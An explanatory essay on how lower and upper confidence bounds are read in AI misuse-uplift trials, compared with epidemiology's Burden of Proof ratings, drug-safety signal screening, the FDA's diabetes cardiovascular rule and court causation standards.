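# Lower confidence bounds in claims of AI uplift to malicious users, and their effect on release decisions

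## Uplift trials and the bounds of a confidence interval

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people with a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task, and compare their results. The model's uplift is how much better people do with it than with the other resources available to them, usually the internet. Some trials measure uplift in ordinary work such as programming or legal research. Others estimate how much a model would help a malicious user do harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers and governments use these estimates when they decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it.

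Most of the trials are small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials or were running one, and the median trial they discussed had 110 participants. With so few people, chance differences between the groups can change the result a lot. Careful researchers therefore report a confidence interval with their best estimate, and the interval is often so wide that its lower bound suggests a harmless model and its upper bound a dangerous one. A release decision can then depend on which part of the interval the decision-maker looks at.

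### The parts of a trial

Statisticians call the two groups arms. People in the treatment arm get the model, usually along with the internet, and people in the control arm get the internet alone. Keeping AI out of the control arm takes effort now that search engines write their own summaries. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and blocked large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) on the control arm's laptops and on the network. Still, 4 of the 76 people in that arm admitted to using AI occasionally. The meaning of the result also depends on what the control arm can use. Some of the trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed allowed it only basic search, while others gave it human experts or other software, and the same model will look less useful compared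 with an expert than with basic search.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set a proxy task, a safer one that needs some of the same skills. The cheapest proxy is a written plan. In a trial by the developer Anthropic, summarised by the Future of Life Institute, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial done entirely on computers, with multiple-choice questions, short written answers and longer tasks that needed some programming. Laboratory work is closer to what building a weapon involves, but it is much slower. The eight-week laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

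The participants are proxies too, because trials cannot recruit actual attackers. The students and contractors who stand in for them have different motives and often less practice at using AI. Most of the experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, thought that participants should have training in AI tools or already know them if the aim is to find out the most a model could contribute.

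Participants cannot be blinded to their arm because they can see whether they are talking to a chatbot, and their expectations of AI may change how hard they try. Graders can be blinded, and to do this Hong and colleagues gave every participant a pseudonym like "Wise Wolf", had two couriers collect the samples, and mixed samples from both arms before anyone assessed them.

The grader's marks then give each arm an average score or a success rate, and researchers compare the arms by subtracting one figure from the other or dividing. The model's arm may do no better than the other, so an uplift can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word "uplift" because it assumes improvement, and prefers the neutral "treatment effect". The objection is fair, but "uplift" is still the usual term.

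### One invented trial

Suppose researchers recruit 80 novices and assign 40 to work with only the internet and 40 to work with the model. Everyone has two weeks for the same proxy task, and a blinded grader marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Four people in the internet-only arm succeed (10%), compared with ten in the model arm (25%).

The uplift is 15 percentage points as a difference, or 2.5 (25 divided by 10) as a ratio. Epidemiologists call the ratio a risk ratio. Here the "risk" is the chance of success, and a ratio of 1 means that the model had no effect. The two forms can give quite different impressions. A rise from 0.1% to 0.25% is also a ratio of 2.5, but the difference is only 0.15 percentage points.

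Both figures are point estimates, the best single values that the data give. A different 80 people would have produced different estimates. If two more people in the internet arm had succeeded, the ratio would have dropped from 2.5 to 1.7. The standard error measures this variation. It is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value when researchers repeat a trial many times. For the 15-point difference, the standard error is about 8 points, more than half the effect.

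A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated from the standard error. Its two ends are the lower bound and the upper bound. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, so the interval for the difference runs from −1 to 31 points. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.85 to 7.3. It is lopsided because the bounds of a ratio are found by dividing and multiplying the estimate, here 2.5, by the same factor, here about 2.9.

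The "95%" means that if the researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true ratio. The true ratio is a fixed number and only the intervals vary, so the definition doesn't justify saying that the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying between 0.85 and 7.3. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* calls the meaning of an interval, once it has actual numbers in it, "impossible to describe". *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on the subject, reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain an interval is to contain the true value.

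People who want the probability statement need a Bayesian credible interval. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing which values were plausible before the trial, and updates it with the data. The resulting range holds the true value with the stated probability, provided that one accepts the prior. Suppose a sceptical analyst thought beforehand that the ratio was most likely near 1 and had a 95% chance of lying between a quarter and four. After the invented trial, this analyst's best estimate is 1.8, with a 95% credible interval from 0.76 to 4.1 and a probability of about 91% that the model helps at all. This prior pulls the estimate noticeably toward 1 when the data are sparse, as they are here.

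A one-sided lower bound is useful when only the lower end matters. It is the estimate minus a margin, with no upper limit, and the whole allowance for error is on one side. A two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% allowance, so that in the long run 2.5% of intervals lie wholly above the true value and 2.5% wholly below it. Each end is therefore a one-sided 97.5% bound. In the invented trial, this difference changes the headline result. The lower end of the two-sided 95% interval is 0.85, which is compatible with the model having no effect. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.02, just high enough to support a claim that the model helps, though a stricter method for small counts would put it back below 1. To interpret a lower bound, readers therefore need to know its confidence level and whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

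| Reading of the risk ratio | Best estimate | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided 95% confidence interval | 2.5 | 0.85 | 7.3 |
| One-sided 95% lower bound | 2.5 | 1.02 | no limit |
| 95% credible interval, sceptical prior | 1.8 | 0.76 | 4.1 |
| Two-sided 95% confidence interval, 400 people per arm, same success rates | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

### Two meanings of "lower bound"

AI developers also use "lower bound" in a sense unrelated to sampling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, warns that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". This means that someone with better prompts, further training of the model or more patience might get more out of it than the testers did. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes the same general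 point that a developer's test records what the developer's own methods elicited, and outsiders with other methods can elicit more. The Astra card also reports 95% confidence intervals, so it contains both kinds of lower bound.

Other things being equal, adding participants to a trial will raise the lower confidence bound toward the point estimate. But if participants prompt the model badly, a larger trial will only give a more precise estimate of the uplift from bad prompting. A 97.5% bound has a nominal error rate, whereas the claim that uplift is "at least this much" because elicitation was imperfect has no probability attached and rests on a judgement about how hard the testers tried.

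A low confidence bound suggests that the evidence for danger is weak, whereas the elicitation remark suggests that the danger may be greater than the evidence indicates. A reader who takes "the lower bound is 0.85" in the second sense will conclude that the model multiplies success by at least 0.85, and probably by more, which the trial does not support.

"Upper bound" is also ambiguous. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described its capability tests as a lower bound. When OpenAI updated two models of that family in August, it said that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". The two descriptions can be reconciled, since maximum effort is the highest setting OpenAI ran and the lower bound allows for what an outsider might add. But neither bound is the end of a confidence interval. In the Astra card, OpenAI uses the term differently again,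 counting every refusal as a correct answer and calling the total a conservative upper bound. On one test of 60 questions, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, while chance in the choice of questions would account for only about 12 points either way.

### What the bound is a bound on

The true quantity that a trial sets out to estimate is its estimand. ICH, the international body that harmonises rules for drug trials, glosses the word simply as "what is to be estimated". For a risk ratio, *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) writes it as

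P(Y¹ = 1) / P(Y⁰ = 1),

where Y¹ is the outcome that a person would have with the treatment and Y⁰ the outcome that the same person would have without it, and 1 stands for success. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one person at one time, which is why trials need two arms.

The formula leaves open which people, task, model and comparison to use. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that uplift "is not well defined" until researchers have described the actor, the motives and the resources, and argues that the measure should follow from that description. Even a single trial can estimate more than one effect. The intent-to-treat effect compares everyone assigned to the model with everyone assigned to the internet, whether or not they used what they were assigned. The complier effect covers only those who would use the model if assigned to it. *Principles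 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting both, and considers the intent-to-treat effect suitable for policy questions about wide deployment, where some people will ignore the tool. Malicious users have chosen to use the model, so the complier effect may well be more relevant to misuse.

An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that trials measure how well people use AI for a task now, while those deciding on a release often want to know how well people will use it after a few more years of practice. These are different estimands, and a trial of the first gives no confidence interval for the second.

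A lower confidence bound is calculated from the data and is not an estimand, so it changes with the sample size even if the true uplift stays the same. With 40 people per arm, the invented trial has a lower bound of 0.85. With 400 per arm and identical success rates, the bound is 1.8, although the model is no more dangerous. "A conservative estimate of the uplift" is therefore a poor description of a lower bound. Read as an estimate, 0.85 would mean that the model makes novices 15% less likely to succeed, which is hard to believe when ten succeeded with the model and four without it. The lower bound is instead a measure of how small the true ratio could be before results like these became surprising. The upper bound of 7.3 is a measure of how large it could be, and values near 2.5 fit the data better than values near either end.

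### One result, three decisions

*There is life beyond the statistical significance* urges researchers to discuss the point estimate and both limits of an interval. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to act on the result. Suppose the developer has set a threshold for the uplift that should change its decision, and that this threshold is a doubling of novices' success. The lower bound would have to lie above 2 to rule in an uplift of that size, and the upper bound would have to lie below 2 to rule it out. The invented trial's interval includes 2, so the trial does neither.

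Three people at the company read the result and disagree about releasing the model. The first would release it as it is, because the lower bound, 0.85, is compatible with no effect. The second would strengthen the safeguards first, because the point estimate, 2.5, is more than 2. The third would wait for a larger trial, because the upper bound leaves a sevenfold uplift possible. All three have the arithmetic right. Which of them should the developer follow? Epidemiologists developed the habit of judging a claim by its lower bound for other kinds of evidence. Does that habit suit a claim that an AI model helps people to do harm?

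## How epidemiology judges an association by its lower bound

Epidemiologists often cannot run experiments. They cannot assign people to smoke for thirty years, for example, so they compare smokers with people who chose not to smoke and look for an association, meaning that a disease is more common in one group than the other. Chance can produce an association, especially in a small study. So can confounding, where a third factor accounts for some of the difference (smokers may also drink more, for instance). Studies of the same question also disagree, so it is unclear how far to trust their average.

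An epidemiologist who judges an association by its lower bound checks whether any association remains at the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. If the lower bound of a risk ratio is above 1, chance alone is a poor explanation of the result. If the analyst has also widened the interval to allow for disagreement between studies, that disagreement is a poor explanation too. An association that fails the check may still be real, but epidemiologists rank it lower or wait for more evidence. The check does little to detect confounding, because a confounded result can be as precise as any other.

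The practice is most explicit in a star-rating system for health risks and in the screening of reports about drug side effects.

### The Burden of Proof method

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, estimates how much death and illness the world's main risk factors cause. The studies behind those estimates vary a lot in quality, and expert committees that review them can reach different conclusions. *The Burden of Proof studies* (Zheng, Afshin and colleagues, 2022) proposed a calculation to put the evidence for every pair of risk and disease on one scale.

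The analysts collect the published studies of a risk factor and an outcome, such as smoking and lung cancer, and extract the risk ratios at different levels of exposure. They then fit a curve of risk against exposure, without assuming, as many earlier analyses did, that each extra unit of exposure multiplies the risk by the same factor. For smoking, the risk climbs more slowly after about 40 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year). While fitting the curve, they drop the 10% of observations that agree least with the rest. They also test whether studies with particular weaknesses, such as adjusting for few confounders, have systematically different results. If so, they correct the curve toward what the better studies would show.

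Some disagreement between studies usually remains, and the method's main novelty is its treatment of that remainder. Leaving out the corrections for study design, the model for result j of study i is

yᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ(β + uᵢ) + εᵢⱼ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, γ).

Here y is the logarithm of the reported risk ratio, s is the fitted curve's value for the same comparison, β is the average multiplier on the curve, and ε is chance error. uᵢ stretches or flattens the whole curve for study i, and γ is the variance of those departures. If γ is zero, the studies differ only by chance. A few studies can agree by luck, which would make γ look too small, so the analysts use the 95th percentile of γ's plausible range. They add this spread between studies to the uncertainty about the average curve, which widens the interval.

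For a harmful exposure, they then take the curve at the 5th percentile of the widened interval and call it the burden of proof risk function. Zheng and colleagues describe it as the smallest excess risk consistent with the data. That is a little strong, since smaller values are unlikely rather than impossible. It is a one-sided 95% lower bound, drawn at every level of exposure. To get a single score, the analysts average it over the usual range of exposure:

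score = average of ln B(x), for x from the 15th to the 85th percentile of exposure,

where B(x) is the conservative risk ratio at exposure x. The logarithm turns a ratio of 1 into 0, so a positive score means that the conservative curve lies, on average, on the harmful side of no effect. The score determines the number of stars.

| Stars | Score | Conservative average rise in risk | Pairs, out of 180 |
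|---|---|---|---|
| One | below 0 | none | 40 |
| Two | 0 to 0.14 | 0 to 15% | 72 |
| Three | above 0.14 to 0.41 | above 15 to 50% | 46 |
| Four | above 0.41 to 0.62 | above 50 to 85% | 14 |
| Five | above 0.62 | above 85% | 8 |

The cut-offs are conventions that IHME chose after consulting collaborators and the people who would use the ratings. Some exposures have no dose, because people either have them or don't. The analysts halve the score for these, since averaging over doses roughly halves it for the others. Such an exposure therefore needs a conservative ratio above 3.4 (1.85 squared) to earn five stars.

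For its conservative estimates, IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study (GBD) Burden of Proof and Risk-Outcome Scores* uses the lower bound for a harmful factor and the upper bound for a protective one, in each case the bound nearest to no effect. Eating 100 grams of vegetables a day is associated with a 19% lower risk of heart disease at the central estimate, and the conservative estimate is a 12% reduction across the usual range of consumption. A conservative estimate in this sense understates the benefit of a protective factor and the danger of a harmful one, whereas most people who work on safety use "conservative" for an estimate that errs toward overstating the danger.

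### Smoking, red meat and alcohol

The association between smoking and lung cancer is about as strong as any in epidemiology. Zheng and colleagues drew on 78 studies and estimated a central risk ratio of 13.4 at 51 pack-years, near the top of the usual range, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 75. The interval is so wide because estimates of the effect's size vary between studies, although few people doubt that the effect exists. The conservative curve still gives an average rise in risk of 107%, enough for a five-star rating.

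The association between unprocessed red meat and heart disease is weak. At 100 grams a day, the central ratio is 1.12, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.25, and the conservative estimate of the average rise in risk is 1%. Lescinsky, Afshin and colleagues (2022), in *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat*, counted 33,490 cases of heart disease among 1.2 million people in the underlying studies, so a shortage of data does not explain the weakness. The pair barely gets two stars. It gets more than one, even though its two-sided interval includes 1, because the score uses the one-sided bound, which is about 1.02 at 100 grams when calculated from the published interval.

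The most recent large use of the method shows how much the ranking can change. In *Health effects associated with alcohol consumption*, Dai, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) rated 20 diseases using 843 studies. The table lists four of these diseases alongside the earlier pairs. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the central ratios apply to heavy exposure, at or near the top of the usual range, while the conservative figures are averages over that range.

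| Exposure and disease | Central ratio at heavy exposure (95% interval) | Conservative average rise | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, lung cancer | 13.4 (2.6–75) | 107% | 5 |
| Alcohol, pharyngeal cancer | 4.24 (3.33–5.40) | 105% | 5 |
| Alcohol, cirrhosis and other chronic liver disease | 4.25 (1.87–9.66) | 40% | 3 |
| Alcohol, oesophageal cancer | 4.32 (0.99–18.8) | 15% | 2 |
| Alcohol, colorectal cancer | 1.45 (1.26–1.67) | 22% | 3 |
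| Red meat, heart disease | 1.12 (0.99–1.25) | 1% | 2 |

Pharyngeal cancer, liver disease and oesophageal cancer have nearly the same central ratio, but pharyngeal cancer gets five stars, liver disease three and oesophageal cancer two. Oesophageal cancer also ranks below colorectal cancer, which has a lower central ratio of 1.45. Oesophageal cancer has a lower rating than pharyngeal cancer despite having more studies (66 against 23), because the results of its studies vary more.

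The central column shows how dangerous heavy drinking probably is, and IHME uses the same kind of estimate to count deaths. *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors* reports conservative scores for 211 risk-outcome pairs alongside the ordinary risk ratios, but bases its estimates of death and illness on the ordinary ratios. An earlier round of that project attributed 896,000 deaths in 2019 to unprocessed red meat, which Lescinsky and colleagues rated at no more than two stars for any disease they examined.

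Zheng and colleagues think individuals can reasonably pay less attention to one-star risks, but they say policy-makers would be unwise to ignore every risk with one or two stars, because one-star risks are unlikely to all be harmless. Exposure also matters, since a weak risk that nearly everyone is exposed to can do more harm than a strong one that affects few people.

### The dispute over the width of the interval

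Six months after the method appeared, Glenn, Gu and colleagues (2023), a group based mainly at Harvard, argued in *Concerns about the Burden of Proof studies* that its intervals were far too wide and that its star ratings could undermine sound health advice. Their main example was red meat and type 2 diabetes. At 100 grams a day, Lescinsky and colleagues had estimated a risk ratio of 1.23, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.52. Glenn and colleagues reanalysed the studies with a standard method that also allows for differences between them, and got 1.24, with an interval from 1.12 to 1.36. The central estimates are nearly identical, but only the second interval has a lower bound above 1, the risk ratio that means no effect.

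An invented example shows how two competent groups can reach such different conclusions. Suppose the true ratio varies from study to study around 1.5, with about two-thirds of studies between 1.1 and 2.0, and each study measures its own ratio with a standard error of about 10%. The standard 95% interval for the average ratio runs from 1.2 to 1.8 after ten studies and from 1.4 to 1.7 after forty. The range in which the next study's true ratio should fall is 0.81 to 2.8 after ten studies and 0.83 to 2.7 after forty. More studies of the same kind make the estimate of the average more precise, but they don't reduce the variation between studies.

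The IHME team defended its wider interval in *Reply to: Concerns about the Burden of Proof studies* (Aravkin, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that the classic interval keeps shrinking as studies accumulate, even if each new study contradicts the one before. Theirs is a prediction interval, which estimates how much the findings of a large, high-quality new study might vary. They publish both intervals, and they think unexplained disagreement between studies should lower a rating.

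The two groups have put bounds on different estimands. The interval of Glenn and colleagues is the relevant one for a health ministry that wants to know whether red meat goes with more diabetes on average across the populations studied, and on that question the evidence looks good. The wider interval is more useful to someone who wants to apply the result to a new population, or who suspects that the studies differ because some have unmeasured biases. It still protects only partly against bias. If every study errs in the same direction, the studies will agree, γ will be small and the lower bound will look reassuringly high. Zheng and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

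Glenn and colleagues also complain that new studies with clear results may have little effect on the ratings. The invented example supports this, since adding forty studies that look consistent would hardly move the bound if the old disagreement remained. Zheng and colleagues call for more large, high-quality research on red meat. That research would raise the rating only if it showed why the earlier studies differed or was good enough to replace them.

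Their most damaging example is smoking and heart disease. The method gives it three stars, meaning moderate evidence, based on 60 studies, and gives smoking and lower back pain a similar rating based on only six. Yet the US Surgeon General's reports have treated smoking as a cause of heart disease for more than four decades, and researchers have documented at least six biological mechanisms. Aravkin and colleagues did not answer this example. According to IHME's public tool, *Burden of Proof* (2024), a rating depends on both the size of the risk and the consistency of the findings, and this combination seems to be the main fault. An exposure that raised risk by exactly 10%, with no uncertainty, would get two stars and the label "weak evidence" because the effect is small.

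Glenn and colleagues would prefer researchers to pool the original records of individual participants, and expert reviewers to also weigh trials, animal studies and biological mechanisms. For example, randomised trials show that red meat raises LDL cholesterol compared with plant protein, and LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease. The IHME team replied that individual records are rarely available, and that pooled studies can hide disagreement too. Neither side claims that a lower bound alone can settle whether an association is causal, and IHME offers its ratings as an input to expert committees.

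### How drug-safety screening uses a lower bound

Drug regulators use lower bounds on much weaker evidence. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports of suspected side effects. The FDA, the US drug regulator, received 770,000 reports about drugs in 2013 and had more than 7 million on file by spring 2014. The reports don't include how many people took a drug without a suspected side effect, so analysts can't calculate a risk from them. Instead, they use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether an event is reported with a drug more often than would be expected from the rest of the database.

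If a drug and an event are unrelated, the expected number of reports mentioning both is the number that mention the drug times the number that mention the event, divided by the total. In a database of 10 million reports, of which 1,000 mention the drug and 5,000 mention the event, the expected number is 0.5. If three reports mention both, the ratio of observed to expected is 6.

With rare events, this ratio can be absurdly high. If the drug has 100 reports and the event has ten, the expected count is 0.0001, and a single report naming both gives a ratio of 10,000. That report may be a coincidence or a typing error. A large database contains several million potential combinations of drug and event, according to Oracle's *Signal detection methods*, a guide to screening software. Combinations with only one report would therefore fill the top of a list ranked by raw ratio.

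The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which screens the World Health Organization's database, deals with this through a measure called the information component, or IC. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* gives the usual formulas, where N is the observed count and E the expected one:

IC = log₂[(N + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

IC025 = IC − 3.3(N + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(N + 0.5)^(−3/2)

An IC of 0 means that the number of reports equals the number expected, and each additional point means that the ratio of observed to expected reports doubles. Adding 0.5 to both counts pulls the IC toward 0 when the counts are small. IC025 is the lower limit of the IC's 95% interval, and a combination counts as a signal if IC025 is above 0.

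For the single report with a ratio of 10,000, the IC is log₂(1.5/0.5001), or 1.58. The two subtractions total 3.78, so IC025 is −2.2 and there is no signal. The earlier combination, with three reports and a ratio of 6, also gives no signal, since its IC025 is −0.26. A combination with 100 reports where 50 would be expected has a ratio of only 2, but its IC025 is 0.66, which is a signal.

Turning the formula round gives the smallest ratio that can raise a signal for each number of reports.

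| Reports of the combination | Smallest ratio that raises a signal |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none is large enough |
| 3 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.3 |

One or two reports can never produce a signal, however rare the event, because the added 0.5 keeps the IC smaller than the amount subtracted from it. Many analysts also set a separate minimum of three reports, which is redundant with this formula.

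For the same purpose, the FDA usually calculates the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), a Bayesian estimate of the ratio of observed to expected reports. The prior comes from the database itself, where most combinations are unremarkable, so it pulls estimates based on few reports strongly toward 1. In the FDA's example, a combination with one report and a raw ratio of 10,000 has an EBGM close to 1. EB05 is the lower end of the 90% interval around the EBGM. *No evident association between efavirenz use and suicidality* explains that the true ratio has about a 5% probability of being below EB05, and uses the common rule that an EB05 of 2 or more is a potential signal. This is stricter than requiring an IC025 above 0, because the lower bound must indicate at least twice as many reports as expected, not just more than expected.

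A table in *Comprehensive Analysis of Ozanimod-Related Adverse Events Based on the FAERS Database* shows the effect in real reports to the FDA about ozanimod, a drug for multiple sclerosis and ulcerative colitis. Stomach infection with *E. coli* has three reports and a reporting odds ratio, which is closely related to the ratio above, of about 18. Lymphopenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells, has 78 reports and an odds ratio of about 20. Although the odds ratios are similar, the IC025 values are 0.32 and 3.64, equivalent to lower bounds of about 1.2 and 12 times the expected count.

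The top entry in the same table is relapse of multiple sclerosis, with 548 reports and an IC025 of 5.08. People who take ozanimod have relapses because many of them have multiple sclerosis, and a lower bound that allows for small numbers of reports can't correct for that. For this reason, the FDA does not treat a signal as proof of cause. Its staff read the individual cases and look for other data. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *What is a signal?* likewise describes the information in a signal as inconclusive and says it may change as reports accumulate.

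### What the screen delays and misses

Using a lower bound reduces false signals but also lowers sensitivity, a trade-off the FDA acknowledges in its use of EB05. The IC formula gives an idea of the delay. Suppose a drug triples the reports of some event, so that six arrive each year instead of the expected two. If they arrive evenly, IC025 first passes 0 at the seventh report, after 14 months. A cruder rule, requiring three reports and a raw ratio of at least 2, would have produced a signal after six months, but it would also have produced many other signals.

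It is hard to establish how many real reactions are detected late because of the lower bound, since a reaction that never becomes a signal may never be properly studied. Screening also misses some reactions for reasons that have little to do with the bound. For the asthma drug montelukast and photosensitivity, an abnormal reaction to sunlight, one analysis found 19 reports where 29.5 would be expected. The ratio of observed to expected reports is below 1, so even the central estimate does not suggest a problem. But three patients improved when they stopped the drug, and in two the reaction came back when they took it again. A clinician would take those histories seriously, but automated screening gives them no more weight than any other report.

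Screening can also find a problem before the people it assists do. A retrospective analysis of the FDA's reports on a faulty lead in implanted defibrillators found that data mining could have detected the problem in March 2006. Traditional methods detected it ten months later, in January 2007, and the manufacturer withdrew the product that October. The analysis compared data mining only with traditional methods, so it doesn't show whether a lower bound was the best cut-off.

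### Conditions that make the practice reasonable

The case for using a lower bound is clearest when analysts screen millions of combinations. If they check a million unrelated pairs, each with enough reports for the usual approximations to hold, about half will have a ratio above 1 by chance, but only about 25,000 will have a 95% interval entirely above 1. That is still a lot of false signals, and some researchers set a stricter standard. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs* requires a combination to pass four tests at once, arguing that this protects against chance findings when there are many comparisons. The argument is much weaker when someone is judging a single association that they chose beforehand for good reasons.

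In drug safety, an association that fails the test stays in the database, and analysts recalculate the bound as new reports arrive. Clinicians can raise the alarm from a few convincing cases without waiting for the statistics. IHME similarly expects to revise its ratings as studies appear. A low bound in these systems means that the evidence is not yet strong enough, and treating it as a final verdict of safety would be much harder to defend. Regulators who must decide whether a product is safe enough to sell sometimes use the upper bound instead.

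The decision should also depend more on how good the evidence is than on how large the harm might be. Someone choosing which of 180 health risks to worry about can sensibly start with those that still appear harmful under a conservative reading of the evidence. But estimating deaths requires the central estimate, because adding up lower bounds would use a figure that is too low for almost every risk.

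Finally, the harm that occurs during the wait has to be tolerable. The reports that lift IC025 above 0 describe more patients with the same reaction. In the example of the drug that triples an event, four more people report it between the third report and the seventh. That may be acceptable for a passing rash, because waiting keeps reviewers' attention on better-supported signals, but it is much harder to accept for liver failure. The IC025 formula does not take the severity of the reaction into account.

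## When regulators look at the upper bound instead

People screening for side effects can wait for more reports when an association is weak. A regulator deciding whether to approve a new drug can't rely on the absence of a signal, because a small trial will rarely produce one even if the drug is dangerous. The FDA faced this problem with diabetes drugs, and for eleven years it expected their makers to show that the upper confidence bound on the risk was low enough.

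### Rosiglitazone and the 2008 rule

The FDA had approved diabetes drugs because they lowered blood sugar, which it expected to improve patients' health. But cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of illness and death in people with diabetes, so a drug that lowered blood sugar but slightly raised the risk of a heart attack could do more harm than good. In 2007, Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug already on the market. The odds ratio was 1.43 for a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for death from cardiovascular causes (0.98 to 2.74).

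The increase in heart attacks just passes the lower-bound test, while the increase in deaths just fails it, even though death is the worse outcome and has the higher central estimate. The upper bounds are alarming for both, since they allow for nearly twice the odds of a heart attack and nearly three times the odds of death.

In a background paper for its advisers, the FDA (2018) listed muraglitazar as a worry alongside rosiglitazone. Death, heart attack or stroke occurred in 35 of 2,374 patients on muraglitazar and 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups, a risk ratio of 2.23 with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 4.66. In July 2008, most of the agency's advisers thought companies should have to show that the upper bound was below a limit somewhere between 1.2 and 1.4.

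That December, the FDA adopted a two-stage rule in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document for drug companies. The company compares major cardiovascular events in patients on the new drug with those in a control group, and the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio determines the next step.

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|
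| 1.8 or more | It should run a large safety trial before applying |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA may approve the drug, but will generally require a further trial to get the upper end below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA may approve the drug, generally without a further cardiovascular trial |

Approval also depended on the drug's benefits, and the FDA considered the rest of the interval too. It warned that a point estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8. If the point estimate is 1.5 and the upper bound is 1.8, the lower bound is 1.25, which would be fairly convincing evidence that the drug was harmful.

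### The trials that the rule required

The width of the interval depends mainly on how many heart attacks, strokes and deaths occur in the trial. With two equal arms, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly 2/√d, where d is the number of events. If the drug is harmless and the company wants a 90% chance of getting the upper bound below a limit L, it needs about

d = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln L)²

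events. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 1.28 from the 90% chance. For a limit of 1.8, the answer is 122 events, and for 1.3 it is about 610. If 2% of patients have an event each year, a two-year trial would need about 3,000 patients for the first limit and 15,000 for the second.

The actual trials were about this size. SUSTAIN-6, which tested semaglutide before its approval and was designed to exclude a ratio of 1.8, had 3,297 patients and a target of at least 122 events. SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of saxagliptin, had 16,492 patients.

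The first stage alone is a fairly weak test. With 122 events, a drug that truly raised the risk by 30% would still have about a 44% chance of an upper bound below 1.8. The second stage was meant to catch such a drug, but patients would already be taking it by then.

The need for cardiovascular events also changed who took part. In the main trials before saxagliptin's approval, between 3% and 13% of patients had a history of coronary artery disease. In SAVOR-TIMI, nearly 80% had established cardiovascular disease. Sicker patients have more events, and they are among the people who will take the drug once it's on sale. A company that only had to avoid finding a sign of harm would have had little reason to recruit them.

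By October 2018, eight drugs had completed a trial under the rule, and the FDA reported that none had shown an increase in cardiovascular risk. Some, including semaglutide, lowered that risk. The agency had meanwhile become much less worried about rosiglitazone. It had restricted prescribing in 2010, but lifted the restrictions after experts re-examined the results of a large trial. The lower bound of 1.03 had been a poor guide to whether the drug was dangerous.

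The FDA withdrew the 2008 rule in March 2020 and proposed a replacement in its draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). Companies would no longer have to rule out a set degree of cardiovascular risk for every drug. They would need at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients taking it for a year or more and 500 for at least two years. The patients would have to include 600 with cardiovascular disease, 600 over the age of 65 and 500 with moderate to severe kidney disease. The FDA's advisers had wanted it to require further trials when warning signs appeared during a drug's development, rather than under a single rule for all drugs. The agency could still ask a company to rule out a meaningful degree of risk if a particular concern arose.

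The rule was useful even though the eight trials were reassuring. It may have led companies to abandon drugs they expected to fail, and without the trials doctors would have taken longer to learn that some of these drugs protect the heart. But the trials also gave the FDA a reason to relax the rule. An AI developer would find it harder to rely on a record like that, because each new model is supposed to be more capable than the last.

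### A doubled risk in court

Courts usually put the burden on the person who claims to have been harmed. In an American civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, which means a probability above 50%. Studies of groups can't identify which patients a drug made ill, so many courts convert the risk ratio (RR) into a probability:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR.

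The Supreme Court of Texas, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (2011), explained the reasoning with a disease that affects six in 1,000 people who don't take a drug. If nine in 1,000 people who take the drug get the disease, six of the nine would have been ill anyway, so the drug probably did not cause any given patient's illness. The drug becomes the more likely cause only when the rate among people who take it is above twelve in 1,000, a ratio of 2.

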